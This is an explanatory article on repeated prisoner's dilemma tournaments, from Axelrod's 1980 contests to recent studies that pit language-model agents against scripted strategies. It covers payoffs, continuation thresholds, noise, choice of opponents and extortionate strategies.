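# Tournaments that mix language-model agents with hand-coded strategies to study cooperation

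## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's computer tournaments

A mixed tournament is a computer competition in which large language models play a repeated game, most often the prisoner's dilemma, against hand-coded programs. Researchers run these tournaments to find out how a language model plays when cheating brings a higher score at once but cooperation brings a higher score in the long run. The hand-coded programs are useful because their rules explain every move they make. Tit for tat, the best known, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. A language model has no such rule to look up, so when it plays tit for tat, researchers have to interpret only the model's moves.

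Here, an LLM agent is a player whose moves a language model produces from a text that gives the rules and the history of play. A scripted strategy is a player that follows a fixed, hand-coded rule, which may include randomness. If an LLM agent keeps defecting against a scripted strategy that always cooperates, it is exploiting its opponent, because it has no defection to retaliate against. If it keeps cooperating with one that always defects, its cooperation does not depend on the opponent cooperating in return.

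*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) used an early form of the method, in which three models played against opponents with different preset probabilities of defecting. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) went further by entering models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alongside ten scripted strategies. Both studies build on two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

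### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The name and the story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used the following points, and Payne and Alloui-Cros kept them:

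| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 points each | player 0, opponent 5 |
| Player defects | player 5, opponent 0 | 1 point each |

The payoffs are T = 5, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the sucker's payoff for cooperating while the other player defects. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second inequality ensures that two players score more by cooperating steadily, which earns each of them 3 points a round here, than by taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5.

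If the two players meet only once, defection is the better choice whatever the opponent does. Against a cooperator it earns 5 points instead of 3, and against a defector it earns 1 instead of 0. The same reasoning holds for the opponent, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

One simultaneous choice is a round, and a series of rounds between the same two players is a match. In a match, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. A player who defects in every round against tit for tat scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while a player who always cooperates scores 3 in every round. Both have 6 points after two rounds. After three, the cooperator leads by 9 to 7, and the lead grows by 2 points with each further round. Defection still scores highest in any single round, but it does worse over the match if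 the match is likely enough to continue.

Knowing which round is last undermines cooperation. Both players have reason to defect in that round because no other round follows it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last, so they have reason to defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Axelrod avoided this problem by leaving the players unsure when the match would end.

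Repetition also means that, when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every opponent, which is the reason for holding tournaments. Axelrod proved this with two opponents. The best reply to a player that always defects is always to defect, but the best reply to a player that cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever, is never to defect, so no opening move is best against both. A chess player can safely assume that the opponent will make the most damaging move available, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the same assumption leads to endless mutual defection. How well a strategy does therefore depends on the field, meaning the set of players in the tournament and the number of copies of each.

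### Two tournaments around 1980

Axelrod thought that existing research gave little practical help with playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most laboratory subjects were new to the game, and theorists tended to study variants that removed the dilemma. So he invited game theorists to submit programs, and received fourteen from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. He ran them as a round robin, in which every program played every other, and also paired each program with a copy of itself and with a program that chose at random. Every match lasted 200 rounds, so a program would score 600 points if both sides always cooperated and 200 if both always defected. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, offered the results as a "primer" on how to play.

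Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average of 504 points a match. It was the simplest program entered. The eight highest scorers were the only "nice" programs, Axelrod's word for those that are never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points a match against one another, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the rest.

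That order depended largely on a program called Downing, which estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of its own moves and chose its play accordingly. It initially assumed that opponents would not respond to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat punished those defections, returned to cooperating when Downing did, and scored 597 points. A nice entry that never cooperated again after a defection scored only 207 against Downing. Downing finished tenth, but Axelrod calculated that it would have won the tournament by a large margin if it had started with a more optimistic assumption.

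Another entry, Joss, played tit for tat but defected 10 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated. In one match against tit for tat, Joss defected in the sixth round, tit for tat retaliated in the seventh, Joss retaliated in the eighth, and the two continued to alternate defections. Joss defected unprovoked again in round 25, which started a second series of retaliation in the alternate rounds, and from then on both players defected every time. Joss finished the match ahead by 241 to 236, a poor result for both. Tit for two tats, a more forgiving strategy that defects only after two defections in a row, would have come first in the tournament if anyone had entered it, but nobody did, even though Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as the sample program.

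Axelrod circulated his analysis of the first tournament before holding a second, which drew 62 entries from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists. Each match now had a 0.346 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody could plan for the last round. Axelrod (1980) stressed in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that entrants could design their programs around the earlier results. Tit for tat won again. All but one of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen. Tit for two tats, entered by the biologist John Maynard Smith, came only twenty-fourth. Some contestants had written programs to exploit lenient opponents. One of these, Tester, never defected twice in a row against an opponent that did not retaliate, so tit for two tats never punished it. The original Fortran code survives, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting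 Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran it.

Axelrod drew four traits from all this:

- Nice: the strategy does not defect first, and so stays out of needless conflict.
- Provocable: it answers an uncalled-for defection promptly, which discourages more of them.
- Forgiving: it returns to cooperation once the opponent does, which keeps a quarrel short.
- Clear: an opponent can work out the rule and see that cooperating with it pays.

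Tit for tat's victory in the first tournament owed a good deal to the format and the field. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the tournament's scores (this Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol). They pointed out that tit for tat can never outscore its opponent, so it came last when ranked by matches won, with none. They then split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for tat won 11 per cent of these two-stage tournaments, against 30 per cent for the program that had originally come second. When they matched only the eight nice programs with one another, tit for tat tied for last. The advantage of niceness was far more robust, since the eight nice programs took 99.7 per cent of the two-stage wins.

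### The scripted strategies

Later studies draw their opponents from a small stock of rules. The table defines the ones that recur.

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round. |
| Always defect | Defects in every round. |
| Random | Cooperates with probability one half, whatever has happened. |
| Alternator | Cooperates, defects, cooperates, defects, and so on. |
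| Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's previous move. |
| Generous tit for tat | Plays tit for tat, but lets some defections go unpunished, at a fixed probability. |
| Suspicious tit for tat | Defects first, then plays tit for tat. |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | Cooperates first; repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after 1 or 0. |
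| Gradual | Cooperates first; answers the opponent's nth defection with n defections, then cooperates twice. |
| Prober | Defects early as a test and picks its later play by the opponent's reaction. |
| Bayesian player | Holds a probability for each of four opponent types (tit for tat, grim trigger, always cooperate, always defect), updates them after every move by Bayes' theorem, and plays the best response to the likeliest type. |

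The same strategy name can refer to different rules. Generous tit for tat forgives 10 per cent of defections in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, but the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives one third for the payoffs used here. The open-source Axelrod-Python library, documented in *Overview of past Tournaments*, has two versions of Gradual, which differ in whether an opponent's defections during a punishment count towards the length of the next one.

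Prober is the strategy that varies most between implementations. The library's version opens with defect, cooperate, cooperate. It then defects for good if the opponent cooperated in rounds two and three, and otherwise plays tit for tat. Payne and Alloui-Cros's version opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate. It then plays tit for tat if the opponent doesn't retaliate, and defects for good if it does. Going by these descriptions, tit for tat ends up cooperating with the library's prober but stuck in mutual defection with the other, so a result against prober means little without knowing which version was used.

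Some opponents are also more informative than others. Tit for tat, grim trigger and always cooperate produce identical records as long as nobody defects, and the Bayesian player cannot tell them apart either until somebody does. Suspicious tit for tat supplies a defection at once. Here are its first five rounds against tit for tat:

| Round | Tit for tat | Suspicious tit for tat | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
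| 1 | cooperates | defects | 0–5 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 5–0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0–5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5–0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0–5 |

Each player copies the other's last move, so in every round one defects while the other cooperates. The score after five rounds is 10–15, and suspicious tit for tat has the same 15 points it would have earned from five rounds of mutual cooperation. After a sixth round both players have 15, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them 18 each. Generous tit for tat would eventually respond to a defection by cooperating, and from that round on both players would cooperate.

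An unknown player in tit for tat's place would play CCCCC if its rule were always cooperate, CDCDC if it were tit for tat, CDDDD if it were grim trigger, and CDDCD if it were win-stay, lose-shift, where C means cooperate and D means defect. Five rounds against one well-chosen opponent are therefore enough to tell these four rules apart, at least when the player follows a rule without error.

A language model's training data may include tit for tat and its history. In such a tournament, the model plays from written instructions, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) cautions that their wording heavily influences its moves. The model can also give a reason for each move. It may respond differently to the same earlier moves on another occasion, so a single match is weak evidence of how it plays.

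## Match length, noise and the incentive to cooperate

Whether players gain from cooperating depends on how likely they are to meet again, a prospect that Axelrod (2000) calls the shadow of the future. Many tournaments set this likelihood with a termination probability, p, the chance that a match ends after any given round. The continuation probability, w, is therefore 1 − p, and matches last 1/p rounds on average.

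Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which matches had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives average lengths of 10, 4 and 1.33 rounds. Their paper lists the averages as 9, 3 and 1.3. The first two figures appear to leave out the opening round.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, but a later round only counts if the match gets that far, so the expected total is

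R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A player who defects at once earns T in that round. Grim trigger then defects for the rest of the match, and the player's best answer is to defect as well, for P a round. That comes to T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation does at least as well if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Putting off the defection doesn't change this, because after each round of mutual cooperation the player faces the same choice again.

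Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, found a case that sits exactly on this boundary. They asked models for a move after each possible outcome of the previous round, and then calculated whether the resulting strategy was an equilibrium, meaning that neither of two players using it could gain by switching to another. Llama 3.3 70B chose grim trigger at every termination probability they tried. It was still an equilibrium at the highest of these, 50 per cent. (Their paper uses w for the chance of stopping, the reverse of the usage here.)

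Cooperating with tit for tat takes a higher w, because tit for tat forgives. A player can defect, cooperate once to make up for it, and defect again. Alternating like this earns T, S, T, S and so on, an expected total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Cooperation does at least as well if R + wR ≥ T + wS, which gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Tit for tat responds only to the other player's last move, so a player facing it needs to compare only three plans: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating. Always defecting beats always cooperating only when w is below 1/2, the same threshold as against grim trigger. When w is between 1/2 and 2/3, alternating is best. At w = 0.6, for example, it earns 7.8 points, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating and 6.5 for always defecting.

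Here are the expected totals against tit for tat at Payne and Alloui-Cros's three settings, ignoring any limit on match length:

| Termination probability | w | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Only the 75 per cent setting makes cooperation irrational against grim trigger and tit for tat. At 25 per cent, cooperation is still the best reply to both. A model that alternates between cooperating and defecting in that tournament is therefore making a mistake, but against tit for tat it scores only slightly over half a point less per match than it would by cooperating.

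The threshold depends on the opponent. If generous tit for tat lets a defection go unpunished with probability g, cooperation is worthwhile only when w ≥ 2/(3(1 − g)). Payne and Alloui-Cros set g at 10 per cent, which puts the threshold at 0.74, just under their middle setting of w = 0.75. When g is one third the threshold reaches 1, so at any higher g occasional defection would raise a player's score even in an endless match.

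Win-stay, lose-shift is weaker still. Against a constant defector it returns to cooperation every second round, so the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3 in the long run, the same as mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, constant defection earns slightly more in any match that might end. Against always cooperate, always defect, random and alternator, defection is the best reply at every w, because nothing the player does affects these opponents' later moves. A low cooperation rate over a whole tournament may just mean that the field contained many such opponents.

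### A known last round

Reasoning backwards from a known last round leads to defection throughout only if each player expects the other to reason the same way, and a scripted strategy such as tit for tat doesn't reason. In a match of exactly ten rounds against tit for tat, cooperating throughout earns 30 points. Defecting only in round ten earns 32, defecting in rounds nine and ten earns 30, and defecting throughout earns 14. A model that applied the textbook argument would therefore earn less than half of the 32-point maximum. The best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 2 points more than full cooperation however long the match is.

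Pal and colleagues tested whether knowing the exact match length affects cooperation, using Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Every model played every other model and a copy of itself, in 15 matches of ten rounds. When told that a match would last at least ten rounds, all the models cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every match it played and in no earlier round, while the other four models never defected.

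So none of the five reasoned backwards, but that isn't clearly a failure. Defecting early is only wise if the opponent is about to defect too, and these opponents were not. Cooperating in round ten is harder to defend if the aim is to maximise points, because defection earns more there whatever the opponent does. The instructions for these matches may matter, since a model given no aim beyond playing might reasonably settle for 30 points. With only 15 matches in each version, we also can't infer much about how reliably GPT-5 would do this.

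A random end removes the last-round problem, but the player needs to know the termination probability to decide how to play. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave it to the models before every move, and it often appears in the models' written reasons. Stating the probability can itself affect play. Pal and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 defected in every round once the instructions gave a termination probability, even a very small one. Pal and colleagues did not see this in GPT-4o or the other newer models.

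### Caps and shortened histories

Payne and Alloui-Cros also stopped every match at 30 rounds. If both players knew about this cap, they would know that round 30 was the last possible round, and the backward argument would apply again from there. Their description of the instructions lists the termination probability but not the cap, so the models probably didn't know about it. The cap also has little effect on average match length. When the termination probability is 10 per cent, about 4.7 per cent of matches reach round 30, and the cap lowers the mean from 10 rounds to 9.6. At 25 per cent, only about one match in 4,000 gets that far.

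The models also saw at most the last 20 moves of a match. If that means 20 rounds, the earliest moves start to drop out in round 22, which about 11 per cent of matches reach at the 10 per cent setting. This matters most against opponents with long memories. If a model defects against grim trigger in the first round, by round 22 the record shows 20 straight defections by the opponent but not the defection that triggered them. A model that works only from this record can't distinguish grim trigger from always defect. Gradual, which counts every earlier defection, causes a similar problem, but tit for tat doesn't.

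### Noise

Noise is a fixed chance that a player's chosen move is replaced by its opposite. The matches described so far have none. Payne and Alloui-Cros use the word more loosely, for the presence of a random player in the field. Noise is a serious problem for tit for tat. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting, as tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat do when they play each other, until another error occurs. That error is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start mutual defection, which lasts until the next error.

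Without errors, each of the four possible outcomes of a round leads to exactly one outcome in the next, and no two lead to the same one. Errors shift play between the outcomes symmetrically. In the long run the players therefore spend a quarter of their rounds in each, and the average score is

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round,

instead of 3. Two players choosing at random would get the same. Per Molander made this argument in 1985, and Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, confirmed it by simulation with the Axelrod-Python library.

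Two tit for tat players average 2.25 points per round in the long run, however rare errors are, as long as the errors occur independently. A lower error rate only slows the decline in cooperation. If each move has an error probability e, each player's chance of cooperating in round n is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ. With 10 per cent noise, that chance falls to 55 per cent by round ten. With 1 per cent noise, it is still 91 per cent in round ten and takes about 100 rounds to fall to 57 per cent. A short match with rare errors would therefore make tit for tat look far more robust to noise than it is.

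Generosity restores cooperation after an error because leaving a defection unpunished stops the retaliation. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that when both players use generous strategies from a certain cooperative class, play can settle only into mutual cooperation, so they return to it after an error. Tit for tat and grim trigger lack this property. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift recover differently. After one defects by accident, both defect in the next round, score badly, and return to cooperation.

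The long-run averages for two players with the same strategy, in points a round, work out as follows:

| Strategy | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving 10% | 2.91 | 2.52 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving one third | 2.97 | 2.74 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 |

Forgiving a tenth of defections is enough when errors are rare, but it recovers only about a third of the payoff that tit for tat loses when a tenth of all moves are errors.

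These figures are for players paired with others using the same strategy, but a tournament has a mixed field. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a noisy computer tournament in which tit for tat did rather poorly, while strategies did well if they cooperated more than their partners. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that the best remedy for noise depends on the opponents. Generous tit for tat is highly effective against players that have not adapted to noise, but against those that have, it is outperformed by contrite tit for tat, in which a player who defects by accident accepts the retaliation without hitting back.

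Some differences between models have appeared only when moves were noisy. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies before play, which then ran as ordinary programs. With the basic instructions and no noise, programs meant to be cooperative averaged about 3 points a round against one another, whichever model had written them. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, GPT-4o's programs averaged 2.62 points, while Claude's averaged 2.07, which is less than two tit-for-tat players would have scored.

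Noise makes such results harder to interpret because a defection that ends a run of mutual cooperation could be an accident, whereas without noise it must be deliberate. Willis and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty helps conceal restrained aggression. A forgiving program may be handling errors well or letting itself be exploited, and its score against other forgiving programs doesn't show which.

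### The settings compared

Published studies differ so much in length and noise that they often test different things.

| Study | Match settings | Can test | Cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 10%, 25% or 75% termination; at most 30 rounds; no random errors | Whether a model cooperates less when w falls below the thresholds | Recovery from accidental defections |
| *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* | 50 rounds, known in advance, or 5% termination | Play with and without a certain last round | Matches too short for cooperation to pay |
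| Willis and colleagues | 1,000 rounds, with no noise or 10% noise | Whether a written program recovers from errors | A model's own choices from round to round |
| Pal and colleagues (matches between models) | 10 rounds, given as "exactly" or "at least" | Whether a model defects in a known last round | Responses to an earlier defection, since none occurred |

The 75 per cent setting is the only one in the table that falls below the thresholds. Three quarters of its matches end after a single round and only one in sixteen reaches a third, so it shows how models open a match but rarely shows how they retaliate or forgive. Even at 10 per cent, about half the matches end within seven rounds.

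*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* compares 50-round matches, whose ending is known, with matches that have a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round and so last 20 rounds on average. If a model cooperated less in the 50-round matches, the reason might be the known ending or the extra time for relations to break down. A cleaner comparison would give two groups of players the same number of rounds and tell only one group when the match will end. The study repeated every pairing with 20 random seeds, which reduces the effect of luck from random endings. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main tournaments once.

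Long matches can also bring out behaviour that short ones miss. *Nicer Than Humans* used 100-round matches, and according to Pal and colleagues, Llama 2 began to cooperate unconditionally against an opponent that always defected only after round 50, too late to be seen in a 30-round match.

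## Choosing the scripted opponents

The choice of opponents limits what a tournament can show about a model. The table gives a player's total score over ten rounds against each of eight scripted strategies if it always cooperates, defects only in round one, or always defects. Scores against the random strategy are averages.

| Opponent | Cooperate throughout | Defect once, then cooperate | Defect throughout |
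|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Random | 15 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Alternator | 15 | 17 | 30 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 29 | 14 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 27 | 25 | 10 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 5 | 14 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 30 | 5 | 30 |

Always cooperate tests whether a model will exploit an opponent that never retaliates, since defecting in every round earns 20 points more than cooperating. But until the model defects, always cooperate makes the same moves as tit for tat, so the model can only tell them apart by defecting. A model that cooperates for all ten rounds may be one that wouldn't exploit any opponent, or it may just not have tested whether this one retaliates. The moves a model makes after its first unpunished defection are much better evidence of whether it will exploit an opponent.

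Playing against always defect shows how quickly a model starts defecting to protect itself. The model loses only 1 point each time it cooperates, so over ten rounds, one that cooperates every fifth round still gets 8 of the 10 points available. The number of cooperative moves is therefore more informative than the score. Payne and Alloui-Cros included neither always cooperate nor always defect among their ten scripted strategies.

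A test defection that loses a player 1 point against tit for tat loses it 25 against grim trigger if it then returns to cooperating, and 16 if it keeps defecting. So when a model doesn't exploit a cooperative opponent, the reason may not be kindness but the risk that the opponent is playing grim trigger. Gradual falls in between. If the player cooperates again after each defection, it loses 1 point for the first, 4 for the second and 7 for the third.

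Win-stay, lose-shift also leaves the player with 5 points, but for a different reason. It responds to the test by defecting, earns 5 points when the player cooperates again, and so keeps defecting. The player has to defect a second time to restore mutual cooperation, which brings its total back to 30. Including this opponent helps identify models that always try to make up for a defection by cooperating.

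Playing against the random strategy tests whether a model sees patterns that aren't there. A model that takes random's defections as provocations and its cooperative moves as apologies ends up playing tit for tat, which averages 2.25 points a round against random, while constant defection averages 3. Researchers can detect this mistake by checking whether the model cooperates more often after random cooperates than after it defects. The mistake is understandable in short matches, because random's first five moves follow any given sequence in one match out of 32.

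Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a responsive opponent as if it were random. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model, that assumes a fixed probability p that the opponent will cooperate. Cooperating then earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting is always better. This reasoning is correct against a random opponent but wrong against tit for tat, where p depends on the model's previous move.

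A Gemini model reasoned in much the same way in a match that Payne and Alloui-Cros describe. It defected against generous tit for tat in round four because its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, and so seemed likely to defect again. But generous tit for tat defects only in reply to a defection, so its two defections must have been replies to Gemini's own in rounds one and two.

Alternator switches between cooperating and defecting each round. Recognising this pattern doesn't improve a model's score, because defection is the best reply to either move. Only the model's written reasons can show whether it has done so.

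### Provocation and the meaning of "prober"

In ten rounds against suspicious tit for tat, a player who cooperates throughout despite the opening defection earns 27 points. One who plays tit for tat earns 25, and one who responds to the opening defection by defecting in every later round earns 13.

Prober also provokes, but the version in Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.prober* punishes leniency, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros's punishes retaliation. Over ten rounds the scores come out as follows:

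| Player | Against the library's prober | Against Payne and Alloui-Cros's prober |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | 6 | 27 |
| Plays tit for tat | 29 | 14 |

The same forgiving model would look foolish in one study and sensible in the other. UBC's *Blockly tutorial*, a guide to a teaching tool, gives a third rule under the same name. This rule opens like the library's version, but it cooperates forever if the opponent defects in round two and cooperates in round three.

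Payne and Alloui-Cros write that prober is sometimes called tit for two tats, but tit for two tats never defects first, whereas their prober always defects in round two. Written descriptions can also lack the detail needed to reconstruct a strategy. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of strategies* says that the library's developers had to make "reasonable guesses" about the entries in a well-known 2012 tournament. A study can avoid this problem by publishing its opponents' code.

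### Zero-determinant strategies

Constant defection is an easy kind of unfairness to resist, because cooperating with it earns nothing. A harder test is an opponent that takes more than its share but still rewards cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such opponents exist. One player, X, can force a fixed relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other player, Y, does:

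s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

Here s_X and s_Y are the average scores per round, P is the payoff for mutual defection (1 point), and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. If χ = 2, X's gain over mutual defection is always twice Y's.

To play this way, X needs only four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. These make up a player's response profile. For χ = 2, one profile that works is (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), with outcomes in the order of the table below.

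Press and Dyson derived the relation from a determinant that the strategy makes equal to zero, hence the name "zero-determinant". A shorter argument starts from the fact that, over a long match, X's average chance of cooperating in the next round must equal the share of rounds in which it cooperates. The difference between X's chance of cooperating next and its current move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, therefore averages zero.

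| Previous round | X's chance of cooperating next | Minus X's move | (X's payoff − 1) − 2 × (Y's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 | −1/9 | −2 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −9 |
| Only Y cooperated | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the last column is 18 times the number to its left, so the last column must also average zero. This is the extortion relation with χ = 2. Any multiplier of 9 or more gives another strategy with the same extortion factor.

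If Y always cooperates, X defects in a quarter of the rounds and averages 3.5 points, while Y averages 2.25. If Y always defects, both end up with 1. Tit for tat does no better in the long run, because it keeps the two scores equal, and here they can be equal only if both are 1. A longer memory doesn't help Y either. Press and Dyson show that X's score is the same as if Y had played some strategy with no more memory than X's. A language model that uses the whole history of the match is therefore still bound by the relation.

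However, the relation becomes accurate only over many rounds. In a match of n rounds, the expected value of (s_X − 1) − 2(s_Y − 1) can differ from zero by as much as 18/n, which is 1.8 points per round in a ten-round match and 0.6 in a thirty-round match. Including an extortioner would therefore test very little in matches as short as most of Payne and Alloui-Cros's.

The generous counterpart compares both scores with R, the 3 points for mutual cooperation:

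R − s_X = χ(R − s_Y).

Now X bears the larger share of any loss, as with the profile (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) for χ = 2. A partner who always defects against this profile averages 1.89 points while X averages 0.78. If the partner cooperates, both average 3.

Using both extortionate and generous opponents helps a study distinguish models that accept any terms from models that insist on fairness. Cooperating throughout scores highest against either opponent, but only the generous one treats its partner well. A model that accepts any terms will cooperate with both, while one that insists on fairness will cooperate with the generous opponent and retaliate against the extortionate one, even though this lowers its own score. An opponent that always defects separates these models less well, because even a compliant model has a reason to stop cooperating with it.

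Jung and colleagues gave five small open-weights models two opponents of each kind, one strong and one mild, in 30-round matches. The published probabilities correspond to χ = 3 for the strong versions and χ = 1.5 for the mild ones. They call indiscriminate cooperation "passive compliance" and count it as a weakness, but a model that cooperates throughout may be following its instructions well, since it was told to maximise its total score. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating throughout earns about 55 points, compared with 30 for defecting throughout.

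Refusing makes sense if the extortioner might relent. Press and Dyson compare this situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. A scripted extortioner never changes its terms, so refusal gains nothing, but a model lacks this information unless its instructions include it. People seem to respond to the same information. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a laboratory experiment with computer opponents, extortion outperformed generosity when the matches were long and the participants knew they were playing a computer. After learning, these participants cooperated about equally with extortionate and generous opponents. Telling the model what it is playing against is therefore part of the test.

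Press and Dyson also found strategies that fix the partner's score. The profile (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) holds it at 2 points a round in the long run. Since the model can't change its score against this opponent, its moves would have to come from habit, a mistaken belief or some aim other than points.

Researchers can also test whether a model is itself extortionate. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) calculates how far the four cooperation probabilities observed in a player's matches are from the nearest extortionate strategy. This works for players with any length of memory.

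Extortioners are less useful in tournaments where strategies gain and lose copies. Two extortioners with χ = 2 earn only 1 point each when they play each other, and *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that extortioners fare poorly in large evolving populations. Selection could remove them before they had tested a model much.

### How the field decides the winner

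Suppose a tournament of ten-round matches has nine players: eight play tit for tat and one always cooperates. An always-defect entrant earns 14 points from each tit-for-tat player and 50 from the cooperator, for a total of 162. A tit-for-tat entrant earns 30 from each player, for a total of 270. With eight cooperators and one tit-for-tat player instead, the defector earns 414 and the tit-for-tat entrant still earns 270.

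The defector comes last of the ten players when most of the others play tit for tat, and first when most of them always cooperate. The two entrants would tie if four of the nine always cooperated. Changing one or two opponents could therefore change a result such as "defection won" or "the model beat tit for tat".

A more adaptable entrant could defect in round one, cooperate in round two, and then exploit only those opponents that did not retaliate. It would earn 280 against the mostly tit-for-tat field and 413 against the mostly cooperative one, close to the best score in both. But replacing one of the eight tit-for-tat players with grim trigger would lower its 280 to 263, even if it defected against grim trigger from round four onward. An entrant that never tested its opponents would still earn 270.

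The small demonstration field in the Axelrod-Python library has the same weakness. It contains always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, grim trigger and random. Always defect finishes first and tit for tat third, largely because two of the five strategies never respond to defection.

### Axelrod's second tournament, run again

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Vincent Knight and colleagues tested how much Axelrod's results depended on the strategies entered. They got the 63 surviving Fortran programs running and connected them to the Axelrod-Python library. Axelrod had announced that matches would end at random, but he drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Knight and colleagues kept those lengths, inferring one that Axelrod's report left out, and ran the tournament 25,000 times.

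Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the repeat runs of Axelrod's tournament. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31 per cent. It plays much like tit for tat, but it can break out of mutual or alternating defection and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. Axelrod published only one run, so Borufsen's program might well have won with different random numbers.

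Most other programs finished within a few places of their original rank. The main exception was Champion, named after its author, which fell from second to twelfth. Its code did not reset a count of the opponent's cooperative moves between matches. Knight and colleagues corrected the error but don't know whether it affected the original result.

They then took 209 library strategies that had not been in the tournament and worked out what would have happened if any one, two, three or four of them had entered. With one newcomer, tit for tat won 85 per cent of the tournaments and the newcomer never won. Tit for tat won 72 per cent with two newcomers, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four.

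The result was very different when all 209 newcomers entered together, making a field of 272. Strategies tuned by machine-learning methods took eleven of the top fifteen places. The winner, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, chooses its moves from a table optimised by an evolutionary algorithm. It had failed to win when it was the only newcomer in Axelrod's field. The best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in sixteenth place, and tit for tat finished lower.

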